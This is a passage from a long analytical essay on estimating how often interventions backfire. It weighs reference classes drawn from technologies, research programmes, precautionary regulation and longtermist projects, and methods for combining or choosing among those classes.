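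Leaded petrol and CFCs both belong in the numerator of a backfire rate, at least if the alternative is a safer additive or a safer refrigerant. (Compared with having no refrigerators, CFCs may well have done more good than harm.) Neither example provides a denominator. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* covers 14 well-known hazards, including asbestos, radiation and CFCs, and a later volume has a chapter on lead in petrol. For every hazard in the first volume, warnings came and nobody took preventive action; for CFCs, it dates the first clear signal to 1974. A backfire rate calculated from these cases would be 100%, as it would be for McCord's five harmful crime programmes.

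An analyst could try to add the harmless technologies, but would first have to decide what counts as one technology. Leaded petrol might count as one technology, as one of many petrol additives, or as part of the car. Suppose that ten technologies of the twentieth century did more harm than good. If the analyst's list has 500 broad entries, such as refrigeration and the car, the rate is 2%. If the list has five million patented inventions, and still only ten harmful ones, the rate is 0.0002%. A finer list would also have more harmful entries, but there is no reason to expect their number to grow in proportion to the list. It is also unclear whether artificial intelligence counts as one technology or thousands.

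The choice of unit changes the rate even in the weed records. Hinz and colleagues found non-target attack from 13.1% of agents but only 8.0% of releases (122 of 1,517), because governments released some agents in several countries or against several weeds. Both rates are correct, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a new species would want the first, while one deciding whether to allow another release of a familiar species would want something closer to the second. For technologies in general, there is no such decision to base the choice of unit on, so I would not trust a single backfire rate for "technology" even if somebody published one.

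### Research programmes

Research is even harder to count, because a finding has no effect until someone uses it. A drug acts on the patient who takes it, while a paper on how a virus spreads may help a vaccine maker, a terrorist, both or neither, and the researchers usually can't control who uses it.

Biologists call research dual-use when people could readily use it to cause harm as well as to prevent it. By 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered bird flu viruses so that they could pass between ferrets through the air. Supporters said the work would help health officials recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses and prepare vaccines. Critics feared that a modified virus would escape from a laboratory or that someone would use the method to make a weapon. An American advisory board first asked the teams to leave key details out of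 their papers, then backed publication of revised versions in 2012.

That work is hard to score today. No known outbreak has come from it, so an analyst might count it as a success or a null result. But the papers remain available, and someone could misuse them in twenty years. Its benefits are just as uncertain, because officials who spot a dangerous strain draw on hundreds of papers and can't say what they would have missed without these two.

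A programme's effect also depends on what would have happened without it. If a rival laboratory would have made the same discovery a year later, the programme only brought the benefits and dangers forward by a year. It could then have done little good or harm, even if the discovery seems great or disastrous. Nobody can check whether this is true of the ferret experiments, because the alternative cannot be observed.

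Nobody seems to have published a count of research programmes that estimates how many did net harm. People count retracted papers and laboratory accidents, but most retracted papers hurt nobody, and the most dangerous findings may be correct and come from laboratories that have had no accidents. The backfire rate again depends on the unit chosen. If one paper in a field of 1,000 papers enables a catastrophe that outweighs everything else the field achieved, the rate is 0.1% by paper and 100% by field. A funder who wants a base rate for research therefore has to use one from another reference class or proceed without one.

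### Precautions that proved needless

Restricting a technology because of cases like CFCs is also an intervention, and it can backfire too. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the later *Late lessons* volume, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 alleged examples of governments acting on risks that didn't exist, and found that only four were real false alarms. Critics of precautionary regulation often raise such mistakes, but Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of them "is misplaced".

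The four were the 1976 US mass vaccination against swine flu, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. The chapter's full list adds up to 88 cases. Apart from the four false alarms, it contains 28 real risks, 32 cases where the evidence was unsettled and 11 alarms that led to no regulation. In seven more cases, critics had looked at only one of several possible harms, and in the last six, reducing one risk would have increased another.

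Four in 88 is 4.5%, but this is not the share of precautionary regulations that prove needless. Hansen and Tickner took their cases largely from a few books by people who thought regulators overreacted, and nobody knows how many regulations those writers passed over. The result also depends on a demanding definition, under which a case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and there was later "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist. If all 32 unsettled cases were false alarms, the total would rise to 36 in 88, or 41%.

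Hansen and Tickner were also inconsistent. They declined to count nuclear power as a false alarm partly because critics had ignored other concerns, such as radioactive waste. But they counted food irradiation as one by considering only the health of consumers, while granting that nobody could rule out risks to workers. Treating the two cases alike would change the total of four by one, or a quarter. The review still gives good reason to distrust lists of supposed overreactions, since about a third of the entries turned out to be real risks.

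A false alarm is also different from a backfire. The saccharin label was probably a mistake that did little damage, but the swine flu programme did much more. About 40 million Americans had the vaccine, the epidemic never came, and by mid-December 1976 officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people than among others. The programme clearly backfired compared with doing nothing, even if the decision was sensible given what officials knew.

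Conversely, regulators can be right about a risk and still adopt a rule that backfires. Nitrites in cured meat can form cancer-causing compounds, but they also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, so a ban might have caused deaths. American regulators instead ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical, which reduced the cancer risk without bringing back the risk of botulism. An analyst would most want to know the net effect in the six cases of this type, but the review excludes them because they aren't false alarms.

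A count of warnings gives a very different impression. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, reports that 13 of 31 controversial health warnings about technology from 1948 to 1971 (42%) were mistaken. Mazur used cases that another researcher had chosen because they were public controversies, and enough time had passed to settle many of them. His list is therefore a fairer sample of famous warnings than one compiled from critics' complaints, but it is not a sample of regulations, because many warnings lead to no action. Mazur also found that warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions proved right more often than those from government agents or campaigners, so the 42% figure averages quite different kinds of warning.

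### Whether screened technologies can stand in for unscreened ones

The low rates for drugs and weed agents come from technologies that passed safety tests. Most technologies face no comparable test before people start using them. Whether the rates apply more widely depends on how much the testing lowered them.

The history of weed control provides a rough test, because screening became much stricter over time. Until 1960, researchers either did not test agents or mainly checked that the agents would not eat crops. From 1961 they tested more relatives of the weed, and from about 1990 they increasingly included plants native to the country of release. Hinz and colleagues found that 18.2% of agents from the first period attacked non-target plants, compared with 9.9% of those first released from 1991 to 2008. The share that could live on such plants indefinitely fell from 12% to 1%.

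Some of that fall may not be real, because the recent agents have had less time to do noticeable damage. But few people were looking for damage to wild plants in the early decades, so the first-period figures are probably too low. The failures also suggest that testing works. Of the 62 unexpected attacks, 58 were on plants that nobody had tested. In the other four, researchers had tested the plant and missed the danger, but the damage was slight.

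The evidence on drugs suggests the same thing, though less clearly. Downing and colleagues found that safety events were about 2.2 times as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on earlier evidence that a drug is likely to help. But these drugs treat serious illnesses and may be riskier for that reason. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest, so a short review isn't necessarily careless.

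People have spread other living things, such as pasture grasses, with much less screening. *Unassisted invasions* lists 17 high-impact grass weeds in Australia, or 5.0% of the grasses that have naturalised there (formed lasting wild populations). Most of the 17 arrived as pasture plants, and people spread them deliberately because they seemed useful. The 5.0% is about six times the 0.8% for weed agents, but part of the gap arises because the weed-agent figure includes agents that never established. If about 61% of agents establish, a figure that Suckling and Sforza cite, the four harmful ones make up about 1.3% of those that did, which is still only about a quarter of the rate for grasses. The comparison is only suggestive, because the definitions of serious harm differ and some naturalised grasses arrived by accident.

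This evidence suggests that the registered rates are closer to a floor than an average for technologies that nobody has screened. Regulators can test which plants an insect eats by caging it with fifty kinds. For the mosquito release, the harm that matters depends on which mosquito will live in a river valley once the local ones have gone, and regulators can't test that in a cage. The release would therefore be largely unscreened for that risk, however many other tests it had passed, and the foundation would be too confident if it relied on a rate of 0.8%.

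## Counting past attempts to improve the distant future

The nudge trials measured outcomes after about two months, and the drug study followed its drugs for about twelve years, but the foundation wants to change a country's mosquitoes permanently. Someone who cares mainly about the release's effects over centuries could reasonably argue that neither record is very informative, and that it would be better to count past attempts to shape the distant future.

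Longtermists have the most reason to want such a count. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what we do today. If that is right, the backfire rate for attempts to improve the far future matters most.

### The record of earlier movements

In *The Base Rate of Longtermism Is Bad* (2022), a blogger who writes as Cold Button Issues accepts that future people matter as much as we do, but expects a movement devoted to them to backfire because most earlier ones went badly. The post discusses a bequest by Benjamin Franklin, charitable foundations designed to last forever, communist revolutions and religions.

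Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, with some of the money locked away for 200 years. By 1990 the two funds held almost $5 million and $2.3 million. The blogger calls this a flop because the money mostly went to a private college, while Franklin's science and diplomacy changed the world. Spending the money on entertaining French diplomats might have done more good. But that compares the bequest with the best alternative, and it probably did a little good compared with doing nothing.

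The Ford Foundation moved to the political left within a few decades, and members of the Ford family distanced themselves from it. The blogger counts this as a backfire from the founders' point of view, which is the one that matters for a backfire rate, and sets aside whether the change was good for anyone else.

Communism is a much clearer case. The blogger estimates that it plausibly killed nearly 100 million people, and most of the harm came within decades, so it is visible even over a short horizon. Religions have shaped the lives of billions of people for centuries, and the blogger grants that they might count as a great success, especially if one of them is true.

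So only one of the four is plainly a backfire in the sense used here, and the blogger describes the survey they come from as a quick look at past efforts. Readers who replied to the post easily found other examples. They named the abolition of slavery, which Lincoln reportedly defended for the sake of "unborn millions to come", the American constitution, which Franklin also helped to write, and the limits on nuclear testing that Kennedy sought partly for future generations.

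Whether those cases belong depends on how strictly one defines the class. The blogger wanted only people who explicitly aimed to help far future generations, which excludes a vaccine that happens to help our grandchildren too. One reader doubted that long-term effects were central to the abolitionists' thinking. Another had a similar doubt about communists, who mostly expected the benefits within a generation or two. A strict test of motive might therefore exclude both the best case, abolitionism, and the worst, communism.

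Another reply was that supporters of perpetual foundations already expect 90% or more of them to achieve next to nothing, and a few large successes to make up for the rest. A sceptical reader answered that start-up investors can point to successes that did make up for the failures, and perpetual foundations so far can't. That seems fair, but it bears on whether such foundations are worth the money, not on how often they backfire. A foundation that achieves nothing wastes its endowment, which does much less harm than a famine.

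The reader who listed abolition and the nuclear limits thought the record was mixed and perhaps fairly good, but added that neither list supports a base rate because nobody had seriously tried to find a representative sample. That still seems to be true.

### The pessimistic induction

History can also be useful without a count of successes and failures. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages trying to do the most good for the distant future. They might have backed the spread of Christianity, perhaps by violence. They would probably never have thought of hastening the scientific and industrial revolutions, which now looks far more valuable. Working harder on the options they knew about would not have helped, because they were missing the most important consideration.

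Philosophers call this unawareness. It covers outcomes a person has never conceived of, and outcomes they can name but can't picture in enough detail to evaluate. The medieval case is a thought experiment, but *Cluelessness* (Anthony DiGiovanni, 2026) also uses real examples. It summarises a series of essays in which DiGiovanni argues that unawareness undermines attempts to do the most good for everyone, everywhere and at all times. Part of the argument is a pessimistic induction, similar to an older one that today's scientific theories are probably false because most past ones were.

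People judge whether an intervention is good by weighing the considerations they know about. Several times, someone has later found a consideration that the original judges hadn't anticipated, and it made a seemingly good intervention look harmful or a seemingly harmful one look good. We have no particular reason to think these discoveries have stopped, so by induction there are probably more to come, and some would reverse our view of interventions we now support.

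People have also discovered that their actions can have consequences on much larger scales than they had considered. Someone might set out to reduce poverty, then notice that farmed animals outnumber people, that wild animals outnumber farmed ones, and that beings in the far future may outnumber all of them. Their estimate of what a poverty programme does for poor people could be accurate and still cover only a tiny part of the programme's total effect.

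DiGiovanni doesn't think this should make us worry about ordinary decisions. We understand how sandwiches work, and billions of people have eaten them safely, so we can ignore the possibility that some undiscovered consideration makes eating one disastrous. We have neither such understanding nor such a record of success with the far future.

### Eating less beef and more chicken

In July 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence to do the most good, invited questions about the essays. In the thread, Tremlett and DiGiovanni's *AMA* (2026), a reader named Ben West asked for the clearest case of a reversal. DiGiovanni suggested campaigns to persuade people to eat less beef. Many people who cared about animals thought these were clearly good until they learned that those who give up beef may eat more chicken.

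The problem is that chickens are small. According to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Small animal replacement problem* (2018), a chicken yields about 5 pounds of meat and a cow about 750. Suppose someone gives up 75 pounds of beef a year, which spares a tenth of a cow. If they replace a share s of that weight with chicken, they eat 75s ÷ 5 = 15s more chickens. If a cow's suffering counts for k times as much as a chicken's, the change does harm overall when

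15s > 0.1k, or s > k ÷ 150

With k = 1, replacing more than 0.67% of the beef with chicken is enough to cancel the benefit, which is half a pound of chicken in a year. Even with k = 10, one extra chicken is enough. Charity Entrepreneurship thinks chickens on factory farms have much worse lives than cows, which would lower both k and the threshold.

This shows only that the campaigns would backfire if people replaced the beef. *Quantifying The Small Body Problem*, a 2025 Faunalytics meta-analysis by Hankins, Thompkins and Troy, tested whether they do by pooling studies of attempts to get people to eat fewer animal products. It found no overall increase in eating small animals, but also no overall decrease in eating animals of any size. The results varied so much between studies that some campaigns apparently did lead people to eat more chicken or fish. Faunalytics concluded that the campaigns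 "do not appear to be backfiring", but advised treating this with caution.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because replacing about 1% of the beef could be enough to do harm, and studies that disagree this much are unlikely to detect such a small change. But if a typical campaign doesn't get anyone to eat less beef, there is nothing to replace, and the campaign does neither good nor harm.

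The discovery of the replacement problem therefore reversed many people's judgement of the campaigns, but nobody yet knows whether the new judgement is correct, so counting reversed judgements isn't the same as counting backfires. The example also concerns chickens alive this decade, so it isn't an attempt to improve the distant future. DiGiovanni says that clear reversals are harder to find among long-term projects because their supporters usually admit to being very unsure from the start.

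### Why the conclusion is not a rate of one half

It would be easy to conclude from the induction that far-future interventions backfire about half the time. A simple model even gives that answer. Suppose that n important considerations remain undiscovered, and that each has a chance q of reversing the apparent sign of an intervention, independently of the others. The present judgement is wrong if the number of reversals is odd, which has probability

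(1 − (1 − 2q)ⁿ) ÷ 2

With q = 10%, the chance of being wrong is 10% for one undiscovered consideration, 24% for three and 45% for ten. It approaches 50% but never reaches it. The present judgement is therefore always more likely to be right than wrong, and some of DiGiovanni's critics hold that being even slightly more likely to be right is enough to justify acting.

DiGiovanni denies that we can assume we are more likely to be right than wrong. We have no grounds for choosing 10%, or any particular n. The considerations we know about also aren't a random sample, since people may tend to notice the ones they find interesting. If people also tend to notice the ones that favour their own plans, the chance of being wrong could be well above half. The evidence then supports a range of probabilities that includes 50%, and choosing any single number from that range, even 50%, would be arbitrary.

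The same goes for an intervention's expected value, the average of its possible effects weighted by their probabilities. With imprecise values, a decision maker uses a set P of all the ways of assigning probabilities and values that the evidence leaves open. Option A is better than option B only if

Eₚ(A) > Eₚ(B) for every p in P

where Eₚ is the expected value under assignment p. If some assignments favour A and others favour B, the two options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good either.

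A small improvement shows the difference between incomparable and equally good. Suppose that the mosquito release is worth somewhere between −40 and +60, depending on the assignment, and that doing nothing is worth 0. The foundation now offers to dig wells in the villages as well, which adds 1 under every assignment. If the release and doing nothing had been exactly equal, the wells would settle the matter. But the release with wells is worth between −39 and +61, and the foundation is no nearer to a decision. (It can still say that releasing with wells beats releasing without them, because that comparison comes out the same way every time.)

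Someone who believed in a precise 50% backfire rate would be in a different position. If the possible gains and losses were the same size, the release would be exactly as good as doing nothing, and the wells would be reason enough to go ahead. If the gains were larger than the losses, they should go ahead even without the wells.

Greaves and MacAskill don't think unawareness calls for anything so drastic. They argue that we always decide with incomplete models, and that acting on what we know isn't irrational just because learning more might change our minds. We can still rank the options we have thought of, even if there are others we haven't. We can account for outcomes we haven't thought of by adding a "catch-all" possibility to the calculation.

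DiGiovanni answers that the catch-all also needs a value, and that nothing tells us what it should be. Not knowing whether the unknown benefits or the unknown harms are larger is no evidence that they cancel out, so it doesn't justify setting the value to zero.

This seems right, but it doesn't show that the range of values includes zero. If the release were worth between +5 and +60, its value would be imprecise, but the foundation should still go ahead. Greaves and MacAskill think that no plausible amount of imprecision would overturn their case, though they find this less clear than their claim that no reasonable precise estimate would. DiGiovanni accepts that the disagreement is partly due to differing intuitions about how far to extrapolate from past discoveries. More than twenty essays on the argument appeared for the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), and at least two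 of them were against the rule that A must win under every assignment.

Even if the foundation's options are incomparable, it still has to choose. DiGiovanni claims only that the foundation can't make this choice out of concern for total consequences, so it can still choose on the basis of honesty, compassion and other values.

### Whether the discoveries are still coming

One of West's objections in the thread was that people already knew about the risks in DiGiovanni's examples and had misjudged them. West remembered reading about the replacement of beef with smaller animals in a 2007 post, eleven years before Charity Entrepreneurship's article, and said that people had also long discussed the alleged backfire of early warnings about AI. The distinction matters because people can improve their estimate of a risk they know about but can't estimate one that nobody has thought of.

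DiGiovanni replied that these are cases of coarse awareness, in which people had a rough idea that something might go wrong but gave it too little weight because they hadn't worked out how it would happen. Someone might know, for example, that a diet campaign could have side effects without ever having compared the weight of a chicken with that of a cow. This is a sensible description of how people underestimate risks, but it also fits many ordinary mistakes. Engineers often misjudge known risks because they lack detail, and the usual remedy is to get the detail. If every such case counts as unawareness, the induction has many examples but is much weaker.

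West also thought few of the reversals were clear. In a clear reversal, someone goes from being confident that an intervention is good to being confident that it is bad. DiGiovanni considers that too high a bar, since moving from hopeful but unsure to doubtful but unsure also shows that the first judgement was fragile. But such a move is only weak evidence of fragility. If an estimate of +1 has a margin of error of 50 either way, almost any new fact could turn it into −1, and it would be odd to call that fact a crucial discovery.

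Finally, West said that the discoveries seem to have slowed. People in effective altruism, the movement the EA Forum serves, used to talk a lot about finding the next overlooked cause, but at today's conferences they mostly discuss more precise versions of what they were discussing in 2016. If so, that is some evidence that fewer big considerations remain, though the movement's search methods may only find certain kinds. West allowed that the movement might be bad at looking, or that the next big discovery might not have come yet.

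Another participant, mal_graham, asked why anyone would look for reversals in such a young movement when there are a thousand years of history to search. Alchemists looking for a way to live forever invented gunpowder, and could hardly have imagined modern warfare. This is a better example of unawareness than the diet campaigns. But mal_graham recognised that someone else would probably have invented gunpowder eventually, so the harm to count is whatever came from having it earlier. West answered that research on historical persistence generally finds weaker long-run effects than people imagine, which would mean that most old interventions did little lasting good or harm.

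### What to count and how to score it

Suppose 200 groups ran campaigns against beef before anyone pointed out the replacement problem, and all of them did harm. This counts as 200 backfires if the unit is the intervention, one backfire if it is the movement, and one reversal if it is the discovered consideration. The pessimistic induction is based on the number of discoveries, but a funder wants to know about interventions, and there is no fixed ratio between the two. The induction also has no denominator, because nobody has listed the discovered considerations that left an intervention looking as good as before. The known reversals therefore have the same defect as McCord's five harmful crime programmes.

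Many of the cases aren't independent either. Communist revolutionaries read the same books and copied one another's methods. Statisticians estimate how many independent cases a group of n similar ones is worth with the formula

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between their outcomes. Twenty revolutions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two independent cases. The reversals that DiGiovanni cites may overlap in a similar way, since a fairly small group of people found many of them while thinking about related problems.

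The hardest problem is that nobody has seen how any of these attempts turns out. Franklin's 200 years is a very short follow-up if the future lasts for millions of years. Hastening the scientific revolution looks like an excellent idea today, but it would turn out to be a terrible one if some later technology wiped us out. The count also depends on the values of whoever is judging the attempts. A devout Christian might well think that medieval missionaries chose the best intervention available.

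DiGiovanni thinks that in principle we would not need to observe the far future if we had a good enough theory of how present actions affect it. One difficulty is testing such a theory. An analyst could check its predictions over the next few years, but DiGiovanni sees no reason to expect that short-term accuracy would carry over to the far future. For the mosquito release, a good forecast of malaria cases in year five would be very useful to the villages but little help in predicting which species will live in the valley in a thousand years.

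## Rejecting reference classes or combining several

The records of social programmes, technologies and attempts to shape the far future all leave out something important about the mosquito release. The foundation's board might therefore do without a reference class and estimate the risk from what its biologists know about gene drives and the local insects. Or it might combine the rates from all the classes, so that its members don't have to agree on which one is right.

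### Yudkowsky's similarity test

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, defended the first approach in a 2010 online argument. The argument was partly about cryonics, the practice of freezing people who have just died in the hope that future doctors can revive them. A sceptic put cryonics in the class of things that promise eternal life, which includes many religions and, the sceptic said, no successes. Others put it in the class of techniques for reviving people doctors would once have given up for dead, which includes CPR and heart transplants. Someone then put the sceptic's own doubts in the class of "beliefs the future will be just like the past", gave that class a success rate of zero, and invited the sceptic to respond. People call this kind of dispute, in which each side answers with another reference class, reference class tennis.

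Yudkowsky thought a reference class works well when there are a dozen or so past examples and the new case differs from them no more than they differ from one another. For example, someone can predict how long their Christmas shopping will take from how long it took in earlier years. He later compared this kind of forecast to drawing another sample from the same bag, and said that when the new case differs more from the past examples, the forecaster is only making an analogy.

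A proposal for another drug court passes this test easily. The mosquito release fails it if the class is weed control agents. Those were all insects or fungi that governments released to attack a plant, whereas the foundation's mosquitoes would carry an engineered gene meant to wipe out their own population.

An intervention passes the test more easily when the class is varied. Malaria programmes include bed nets, insecticides, drugs and swamp drainage, which differ so much from one another that a gene drive might not stand out. It would fit even more easily into the class of all attempts to improve anything, but the backfire rate for that class would be nearly useless to the foundation. The test is therefore better at ruling out narrow classes than at choosing between broad ones.

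The result also depends on which features one compares. The mosquitoes are a lot like a weed-eating beetle in that they breed and nobody can recall them, but very different in what they do to their own species. Deciding which of these features matters takes some view of what makes releases go wrong, which is the knowledge about causes that Venn thought the statistics could not supply.

Yudkowsky also argued that when the question is about the world twenty or more years from now, picking one class out of a hundred candidates amounts to assuming the conclusion. The foundation's board could do this too. Members who had made up their minds before looking at any history could cite malaria programmes, at 2%, if they want to go ahead, or permanent changes, at 40%, if they don't.

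The other side gave examples of base rates predicting well over long periods. People who feared in the 1890s that the world would run out of coal, or in the 1960s that it would run out of food, could have looked at earlier twenty-year periods and expected growth to continue. Yudkowsky's side replied that in these cases things had happened to turn out as they had before, and pointed to nuclear weapons, powered flight and the moon landing, where "it has never happened" was a poor guide. Neither list is a representative sample of long-range forecasts. One participant suggested collecting a dataset of such forecasts and checking how they turned out, which would have been more useful than either list.

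### How well reasoning from mechanisms works

If the board rejects reference classes, it has to rely on its biologists' account of how the release would work, and such accounts have a mixed record too. Researchers in weed control were rarely surprised by an agent attacking a plant they had tested, so finding out what an insect eats was a good way to predict what it would damage. But Scared Straight increased offending, even though it is quite plausible that a teenager who has seen the inside of a prison will try harder to stay out of one.

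A mechanism that somebody has checked, as the weed researchers did, is much better evidence than one that only sounds right. The foundation could check parts of its own case. If a survey found no other malaria-carrying mosquito within 500 kilometres of the release, the risk of a more efficient species moving into the empty habitat would be small, at least for some years. It would then be silly to keep the estimate of that risk at 10% because of what happened with other introduced species.

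But the biologists can only assess the dangers they think of. If they list three ways the release could backfire and give each a 1% chance, their total is about 3%. A base rate from past releases would include backfires that nobody foresaw. This seems to me the best reason to keep some reference class in the calculation, even a fairly poor one. The biologists could add an allowance for surprises, but the natural way to set its size is to look at how often similar projects have backfired in unforeseen ways.

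### Loose uses of "outside view"

Some of the hostility to reference classes is directed at other things people do under the name "outside view". Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, recommended that people who forecast the development of AI stop using the term. It originally meant reference class forecasting, but Kokotajlo had heard it used for extending a trend line, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias and dismissing a claim because it sounds weird. Kokotajlo listed things people call the outside view and things they call the inside view, and one well-known forecasting model appeared on both lists.

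Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses of the term "outside view" involved a reference class. That figure comes from a general impression of many conversations, so it shouldn't carry much weight. The complaint behind it is more persuasive. Researchers have evidence that reference classes improve some forecasts, and people cite it to support methods that the researchers didn't test. For example, somebody who notices a bias towards optimism may raise their estimate of a risk and call this the outside view, although they chose the size of the adjustment by intuition and ignored any biases in the other direction.

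Kokotajlo does not object to reference classes themselves, but wanted people to name the method they are using. A critical review of the essay accepted that the term "outside view" covers different things but did not think this justified banning it, since people also misuse words like "truth" and "capitalism". Another reviewer kept using the term because reasoning from patterns differs from reasoning from mechanisms.

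The essay's advice is useful for claims about backfires even if one keeps using the phrase "outside view". If someone tells the board that, on the outside view, ambitious interventions usually make things worse, the board can ask which interventions they counted and how many of those did harm. Often they will not have counted any, and the claim will be based on a feeling about ambition. Yudkowsky doubted that changing the vocabulary would help. He predicted that people would just say "reference class forecasting" instead and keep choosing whichever class gave the answer they wanted.

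### What forecasting tournaments can show

In a discussion of Kokotajlo's essay, one reader pointed out that reference class tennis ought to be a problem in forecasting tournaments too. Any political event belongs to many classes, and forecasters have to choose between them by fuzzy judgement. Yet base rates seem to help there. If free choice of class made base rates worthless, we would expect forecasters who used them to do no better than others.

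The best evidence comes from a four-year series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned some forecasters to a training course of less than an hour. Everyone then estimated the chances of events such as a Russian missile test before a given date, choosing among 100 to 150 questions a year. The trained forecasters were 6 to 11% more accurate than the control group by Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between each forecast and the outcome.

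The course taught people to look for comparison classes, but it also covered updating on new evidence, averaging independent estimates and avoiding common biases, so we can't tell from this result how much of the improvement came from base rates. The best forecasters also mention more comparison classes when they explain their forecasts, but they may just be more thorough.

The benefit would probably be smaller for the mosquito release. Tournament questions closed within months and forecasters could see their scores, so someone who kept choosing bad classes had a chance to notice. Everyone could also agree on the outcomes, such as whether Russia had tested a missile. To score a forecast that the release will backfire, someone has to estimate, perhaps fifty years from now, what would have happened to the valley without it, so a board member who chose the wrong class might never find out.

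A nudge unit is in a much better position because it could forecast which of its next 50 letters will lower response rates, use base rates for half of the forecasts, and compare the results within a year. Evidence from tournaments should apply quite well to that case, and less well the longer the wait for an answer.

Still, the lack of scoring is as much a problem for the biologists as for the people citing base rates. The reader who raised the point about tournaments also thought that people reason badly about complex social events when they ignore base rates, so a reference class doesn't have to be very good to help. That gives the board a reason to distrust a confident account of how the release will go, but it doesn't help them choose between 2% and 40%.

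### Consulting several classes

The obvious compromise is to use more than one class. Manheim (2020), in *Multitudinous outside views*, argued for this, reasoning that every reference class depends on some model of the world. To predict how long Kim Jong Un will live, a demographer would look at 37-year-old men in North Korea, and a doctor might look at Kim's family (a brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82). A political scientist would want to look at dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Libya's Gaddafi gave up a nuclear programme and was later killed, but Kim is the only one. Since each expert's class reflects what that expert understands, Manheim recommended consulting several.

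Daniel Kahneman gave similar advice in an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023). He deferred to Bent Flyvbjerg of Oxford as the expert, and thought Flyvbjerg would recommend looking at the statistics for several classes. If the classes roughly agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, "you need to do some more thinking".

The foundation's four classes give rates of 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%. Their simple average is about 14%, while their median is 7.5%. The average depends on how finely the board divides the classes. If the board splits malaria programmes into nets, sprays and drugs, each with a rate of 2%, there are six classes and the average falls to about 10% without any new evidence.

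The board could give more weight to classes that seem more relevant, but readers of Manheim's essay pointed out that it would still have to choose which classes to weight. There is no complete list of them, and the ones that come to mind reflect what a person happens to have seen before. One reader liked the essay but thought it left the problem unsolved, and offered $100 to anyone who could solve it by the end of the following year. Manheim replied that weights were better than nothing, but the real answer was to have a useful causal model and apply reference classes within it.

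Manheim gave the example of Tesla's share price, which was about $1,800 when the essay appeared but had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the previous year, so past prices were a bad guide to future ones. Someone who thinks share prices move randomly from their current level will look at the size of past movements instead, and the choice of which shares to compare with Tesla then matters less. For the mosquitoes, this might mean using the biologists' model to identify replacement by another species as the main danger, and then looking for how often pest species have replaced one another after earlier eradications. Asking this is much better than asking how often malaria programmes backfire, though few people have collected the data needed to answer it.

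### Cheng's use of model selection

Lawyers often argue about reference classes, because each side can gain from choosing its own. *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng, 2009) gives the example of someone who develops cancer after a chemical spill and wants to show that the spill doubled their risk. The plaintiff will compare themselves with people who had a low risk to begin with, such as women under fifty with no family history of cancer, while the defendant will point out that the plaintiff smokes. A jury would reject an absurd class, such as women who own blue handbags and like sushi, but lawyers know this and offer only plausible classes, so the jury's common sense doesn't help it choose between them.

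Cheng proposed treating the choice of a reference class like the choice of how complicated a statistical model should be. A very narrow class fits chance variation as if it were a real pattern, like a curve drawn through every data point, while a very broad class misses real patterns, like a straight line drawn through data that clearly bend. Statisticians have formulas for scoring this trade-off, and a court could use one to compare the two sides' classes.

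One such formula is the Akaike information criterion,

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of quantities the model estimates from the data and L is the probability of the observed results under the best-fitting version of the model. A lower score is better, so each extra quantity has to improve the fit by enough to pay for itself.

In the crime prevention studies, the AIC is 188.7 if all 574 programmes share one backfire rate. It falls to 185.4 if Scared Straight has its own rate and everything else shares another, so the council should use the narrow class even though it contains only seven studies. None of the eight studies of employment programmes found harm, but giving only those programmes a separate rate raises the AIC from 188.7 to 190.0. Eight harmless results are too few to justify a separate class when the overall rate is so low.

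This is an improvement on arguing about which class feels right. However, an analyst who singled out Scared Straight only after seeing that it had the highest rate would be overstating the evidence, because one of the fifteen types has to come top and may do so partly by luck. The criterion can't correct for a search it doesn't include, so someone who tries a hundred classes and reports the best score is still playing reference class tennis.

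Cheng limited the claim to courts. Nobody knows how to find the single best model, but a court only has to decide which of two proposals is better. The foundation has no opposing lawyers to make sure that either proposal is any good. Its classes also come from different datasets, with different definitions of harm, whereas the AIC compares models of the same data.

Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, replied that a simpler method would often be enough. The analyst identifies the features that correlate with the outcome, and the right reference class is the set of cases that share all of those features with the new case. If that set is too small or empty, the analyst still faces Venn's problem of overlapping classes, which Franklin considered unsolved. Franklin thought that if the classes conflict badly, any combination of them would be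 unreliable even if it happened to be correct.

Scoring models by their simplicity is also open to a more general doubt. The philosopher John Norton argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that simplicity has no special authority of its own, and that people who appeal to it are relying on background facts about the subject. If he is right, a good AIC score for a class of crime programmes depends on facts about those programmes, such as whether the studies are independent of one another, so judging the score takes some knowledge of crime.

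### Many predictions and a single prediction

Aaron Roth and Alexander Tolbert show in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that the dispute is much easier to settle when someone makes thousands of predictions and sees the outcomes. Suppose a hospital has two models that estimate each patient's chance of readmission, and for many patients the estimates differ by more than 5 percentage points. The hospital splits these patients into two groups according to which model gives the higher estimate, and looks at the larger group.

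In that group, the two models' average predictions are more than 5 points apart. Whatever the actual readmission rate is, at least one model is therefore wrong by more than 2.5 points on average. The hospital corrects that model and repeats the process. Each correction reduces the model's average squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process has to stop. By then, the models rarely disagree by much.

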